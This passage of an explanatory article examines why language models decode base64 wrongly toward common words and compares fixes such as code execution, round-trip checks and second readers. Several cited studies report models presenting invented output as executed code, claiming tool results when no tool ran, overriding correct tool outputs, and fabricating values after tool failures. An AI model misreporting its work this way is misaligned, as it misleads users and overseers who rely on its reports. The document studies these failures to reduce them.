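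A model decoding base64 can recover this way only before it gives its final answer. If it drafts "own" in its chain of thought, it can still check the draft against the encoded string and answer "owl", though its prior toward likely words can also lead it to replace a correct draft with a wrong one.

A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that text can become statistically unusual without becoming wrong. For example, "On my owl" is unusual but correct. The commenter therefore questions the related claim that text becomes less true or coherent as it moves further from the model's training data.

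LeCun's more recent position is close to that of some of his critics. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which a language model generates many candidates and a second network picks the best. LeCun accepts that these systems can reason by searching but says they are "no longer pure LLMs". Miranda likewise suggests that the useful comparison is between models with and without something to check their output.

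These replies show that (1 − e)ⁿ is not a general law for systems built on language models. Even if LeCun were right about long texts, his formula would not explain this error, because "own" is one wrong word in a nine-character message and the error rate is an input to the formula. The prior explains why that rate is so much higher for "owl" than for the other words.

### Letting a second model choose

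*An explanation for every token* suggests that many problems come from the way programs sample tokens, and proposes having a second model choose them. In the post's experiment, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, supplied its five most probable next tokens. GPT-4 received the prompt and the five options, explained its reasoning and picked one.

In one example, when asked for the capital of France, the first model gave "The" a probability of 99.4% and "Paris" 0.4%. GPT-4, the second model, chose "Paris", so it can overrule a very strong preference. It also caught an invalid position in a game of tic-tac-toe. But it introduced an error into a short program by replacing the first model's correct token with its own.

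The author found the method brittle and often less accurate than either model alone. It was also 100 to 1,000 times slower. The method was mainly meant for safety, as the author hoped that a trusted model could control a more powerful one and give a reliable reason for every token. In tests, the second model always picked the token that its explanation favoured.

For "own" and "owl", a second model that decodes base64 more accurately than the first would choose "owl", but one that judged only which option sounded better would choose "own", because "on my own" is a common phrase. This could make the error more frequent than it is with ordinary sampling. The second model also can't choose "owl" if the first model doesn't rank it among the top five options.

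### Revising text instead of writing left to right

A model that could change its earlier words would avoid one of LeCun's objections. Diffusion language models start with masked or corrupted text and improve it over several rounds, so they don't have to write from left to right. LeCun and Manyika discuss the training method in general terms. A program corrupts an example, and the network learns to move it a little closer to the original.

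Such a model could change "own" to "owl" if later words fit "owl" better. The short message "on my owl" has no later words. If the model still gives "own" a probability of 62% given the string and the rest of the phrase, repeatedly choosing the more probable word keeps "own", and resampling produces "owl" 38% of the time. A tester could run the paired strings for "own" and "owl" on a particular diffusion model to see whether it does better.

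Energy-based models, which LeCun favours, give a whole text a single score, and the program searches for a text that scores well. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains the trade-off between these models and those that write one token at a time. A model that writes one token at a time only has to compare the possible next tokens, but it commits to each choice. An energy-based model avoids that commitment, but turning its scores into probabilities would require summing over all possible texts.

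Scoring the whole text doesn't remove the prior either. If the model has learned to score "on my own" above "on my owl" for this base64 string, a perfect search will return the wrong phrase. A score that penalised every mismatch between the re-encoded text and the string would give the right answer, but computing it means running the base64 algorithm.

### What a decoding procedure can recover

The model gives "owl" a probability of about 0.01% without the string and 38% with it. This increase shows that the model has extracted information about the last word, even though greedy decoding still writes "own". Subtracting the prior works because it uses this increase. A model that ignored the last character would show no increase, so no decoding procedure could help it.

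Between these extremes, a decoding procedure can recover some answers, but it introduces a growing number of new errors. Suppose the model reads half of the characters correctly. When it reads an s, the evidence favours "owl" by only 63 to 1, and "owl" has a probability of 0.6%. A weight λ above 0.55 would put "owl" ahead in these cases. Among a million ordinary messages, it would recover about 50 of the 100 that end in "owl", but it would also change about 7,900 correct "own" answers to "owl". Such a model needs to read the string more accurately, or the program has to supply outside information, as the base64 constraint does.

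## Running the procedure in code and checking the result

Every decoding procedure still relies on the model's estimate of which word the string encodes, but a program can calculate the word. Python's standard library includes a base64 decoder, so a model that can run code can decode the string with little more than base64.b64decode("b24gbXkgb3ds"), which returns the nine bytes of "on my owl". The decoder looks up numbers and regroups bits, so its result doesn't change because "own" is 10,000 times more likely than "owl" in ordinary text. The model's bias toward common text may even help it write the code, because the standard call is also the most common one. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding modules that run Python as one way to overcome the effects they found in o1.

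The code has to actually run, though. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined models that worked out a program's behaviour in text. Calculation mistakes were the most common failure and included errors in handling individual bits, which is most of the work in base64. Users can't always tell whether code ran. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes real conversations in which a model invented output and presented it as the result of running code.

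### When the model doesn't use the tool

A model may not run code for a task that looks easy, such as decoding a twelve-character string. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o multiplication problems and the option of running code. It solved the easy problems in text and the very long ones with code. It made errors on the problems in between, which it tried in text even though they were too hard to solve that way. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, used code for anything slightly complex and got every answer right.

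Telling the models to use code didn't reliably help. In a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, they often wrote programs that only checked a guess instead of searching for a solution. The equivalent in the base64 example would be a program that prints "on my own" instead of decoding the string.

Newer models use code more readily. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that, on mathematics problems chosen to encourage code use, Claude Opus 4 ran code 99.8% of the time and GPT-5 73.7%. Developers also encourage code use through instructions, such as a system prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that tells the model to prefer running code to reasoning in words whenever possible.

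Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoPilot*, tested how well a model chooses its own method. Their 2,220 test problems included tasks for text reasoning, ordinary code and three kinds of specialised solver. They used Qwen3-8B to solve the problems, and trained one helper model to select a method and others to write guidance on setting the problem up. The average accuracies were:

| Who chooses the method | Without guidance | With guidance |
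|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model answers directly) | 38.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| Trained selector | 45.7% | 72.9% |
| Perfect selector, using measured results | 55.5% | 84.5% |

When Qwen3-8B chose for itself, its accuracy fell from 42.8% to 26.4% on the text-reasoning tasks but rose slightly on the coding tasks. But choosing first raised the average of another small model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, from 39.0% to 50.8%, and it helped Qwen3-8B on a separate set of unfamiliar problems.

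Base64 decoding is easier to handle than most of these problems because code is always the better method and needs almost no setup. A developer can therefore have the application run the decoder whenever a user asks for base64 decoding, instead of leaving the choice to the model.

The application can also keep a tool from running. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models with simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. Depending on the model, 0 to 42.5% of runs reported tool results when no tool had run. This happened largely because the application let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. Pausing the model after each call would prevent this.

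### When the model copies the string wrongly

The model usually has to write the encoded string into its code. If it writes b24gbXkgb3du by mistake, the decoder will correctly return "on my own". This example is invented, but models do make copying errors in code. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models copied 100 high-precision numbers into a Python program perfectly, but none copied 300 or 500 without error. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to turn 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list, and all three made errors. Some of the data came from repeating waves, so repetition may have contributed to the errors.

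In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of length and repetition separately. Leading models copied random strings of up to 3,000 letters almost perfectly, but when copying long runs of a single letter, they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early.

Limited numerical precision is one explanation. Each extra copy of the letter adds the same small amount to a running total inside the network, and eventually that amount is lost to rounding. The prediction is then the same after 500 letters as after 501, so the model can't stop at the required count. The proof covers only some ways of representing position and excludes RoPE, which most current models use, but small RoPE models also failed on long runs in the experiments.

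Most base64 looks random, so a model should be able to copy a short message safely. Images and program files are riskier because three zero bytes become AAAA, and a file can contain thousands of zero bytes in a row. It is safer for the application to store the string in a variable that the model's code refers to by name, so the model never has to retype it.

Models often fail to recover from a wrong input. Gurram replaced one value in a model's first tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. When the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. A base64 decoder would also give no error message for b24gbXkgb3du, because the string is valid base64.

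### When the model changes the result

A model can also get the right result from a tool and give a different answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasoned its way to 18, ran code that correctly returned 17, and answered 18. This kind of failure made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for each of four open mathematics models on each of four problem sets. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes a milder form, in which models recalculated correct results by hand. With base64, a model might mistake "owl" in the decoder's output for a typo and change it to "own".

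More recent models also compute correct results and then give wrong answers. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator and then answered multiple-choice questions. When they had to open the simulator's report, they computed the right value about as often as when the report appeared in the conversation, but they gave that value as their answer less often. One agent cut digits off the correct value and picked the wrong option.

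The application can avoid this by inserting the decoder's output into the reply and having the model write only the explanation. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for designing genomes, copies numbers from tool results in this way. Its rate of invented numbers is zero by design, while the same models often made numbers up when used without the system.

The decoder should also report an error when its input is damaged. Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models unusable tool results, such as empty or corrupted values. When the tool reported an error, none of the replies were dishonest. When it reported "ok", 45.3% of replies either stated a value that the result didn't support or made up a reason for not answering. Python's base64 decoder skips characters outside its table by default, so a developer should turn on strict checking.

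### The round-trip check

If a model has already answered "on my own", a program can test the answer by encoding it again and comparing the two strings:

| Text | Base64, in groups of four |
|---|---|
| String in the request | b24g bXkg b3ds |
| "on my own", encoded again | b24g bXkg b3du |

The first eleven characters match, but the last is u instead of s. The last character of a group carries only bits from the third letter, so the "n" must be wrong.

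No two messages share a standard encoding, so this check catches every wrong letter. It can give false alarms if the original string contains line breaks, lacks its padding, or ends with stray bits that some encoders leave. For example, a lenient decoder reads both IG93bA== and IG93bB== as " owl", although only the first is standard.

A program that can encode base64 can usually decode it too, so the check is most useful for auditing existing answers or choosing between several attempts. Constrained decoding makes the same comparison while the model is still writing. Checking also works for problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, such as factoring a large number, where a program only has to multiply the proposed factors.

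A model shouldn't do the encoding from memory. If b24gbXkgb3ds is already in the conversation and the model has just called it the code for "on my own", then a model asked to encode "on my own" is most likely to repeat that string. The strings would then match, and the wrong decoding would seem correct. This is a prediction based on how the prior works, and no study appears to have measured it.

Starting a new conversation without the original string prevents the copying, but the model can still encode the phrase incorrectly. If no program is available, the model should write out the steps. Once it has written 46 (the number for "u"), "s" is no longer the likely next character.

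### Whether a model notices the wrong word

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested whether models notice a wrong word in their own replies. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each answered 100 questions with each of 101 substitutes, for 10,100 trials per model. Three of the 19 models then classified all the replies by majority vote.

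Between 1% and 46% of replies commented on the odd word, depending on the model. Between 62% and 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, though some of these still gave the right answer. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been switched. The comments usually described the word as a typing error, the model's own joke or a mistake in the user's question.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. It was higher after the substitutions than in normal replies for all 19 models, but a larger rise didn't mean that a model commented more often:

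| Model | Rise in surprisal | Replies that remarked on the word |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% |

The rise shows that the odd word disturbed the models' predictions, but it doesn't show that the models had identified the word. The test also left out the largest commercial models and may not have activated some models' reasoning modes.

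"Scarf" in place of "the" should be much easier to notice than "own" in place of "owl". In the running example, "own" has a probability of 62% and a surprisal of 0.48, while "owl" has a surprisal of 0.97, so a program that flagged surprising words would be more likely to flag "owl", the correct word.

Larger models can correct some errors. *Judge Decoding* (2025) made Llama-405B begin an answer with the claim that a kilogram of stones is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The model then added "just kidding" and gave the right answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash revise replies in which one person or thing had been replaced with another. The model addressed 75.0% of these errors unaided and 84.4% with a hint from the user. These errors contradicted facts the model could have learned, but a model can't determine what a private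 message says without decoding it.

An older experiment shows why a separate conversation can help. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", and when that answer was wrong, they produced a false justification for it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745.

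In a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT recognised 67%. All of these claims were false, so a tendency to answer "no" would have raised the scores. The new questions were also easier, since checking one factor takes less work than testing whether a number is prime. But asking whether b24gbXkgb3ds decodes to "on my own" is no easier than decoding it, and the likelihood of that phrase still favours the wrong answer.

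### Tasks without an exact check

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words. It should search for the whole passage at once, because the sentences may all appear in the source but not together. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5, asked for a speaker's last three sentences, joined text from different places. Approximate matching helps to find the passage when spelling or punctuation varies, but it would accept "own" for "owl", so the program should then list every difference between the quotation and the source. It is safer still for the model to mark only where the quotation starts and ends, and for the program to copy the text from the source.

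A damaged page has no digital original to search, but a second reading can reveal errors if the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose a collection of pages contains 1,000 unusual words and each reader replaces 5% of them with more likely ones. If their errors are independent, they will both change only two or three of the same words, and comparing the readings will expose nearly all the other changes. If they tend to make the same substitutions, they may change the same 50 words in the same way, and the comparison will reveal none of those errors. Two similar language models are therefore a poor pair. An older text-recognition program is a better second reader because it relies less on which words are likely, though it will make more ordinary reading errors.

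The comparison can also show which differences to check first. If the older program reads "owl" and the language model writes "own", the model has chosen a similar but more likely word, and a person should look at the page. The same rule will flag many places where the model was right, such as where it wrote "the" and the older program read "tbe". Flagging only the unlikely words in the final transcription would miss "own".

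A person or model reviewing the flagged words needs to see the page itself. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), asking "are you sure?" led models to recompute an answer when they had the source again. Without the source, they repeated the wrong value or declined to answer. If a hole in the page has removed the end of a word that starts with "ow", checking the page won't recover the word. The transcription should then show a gap, with "own" in a note as a guess.
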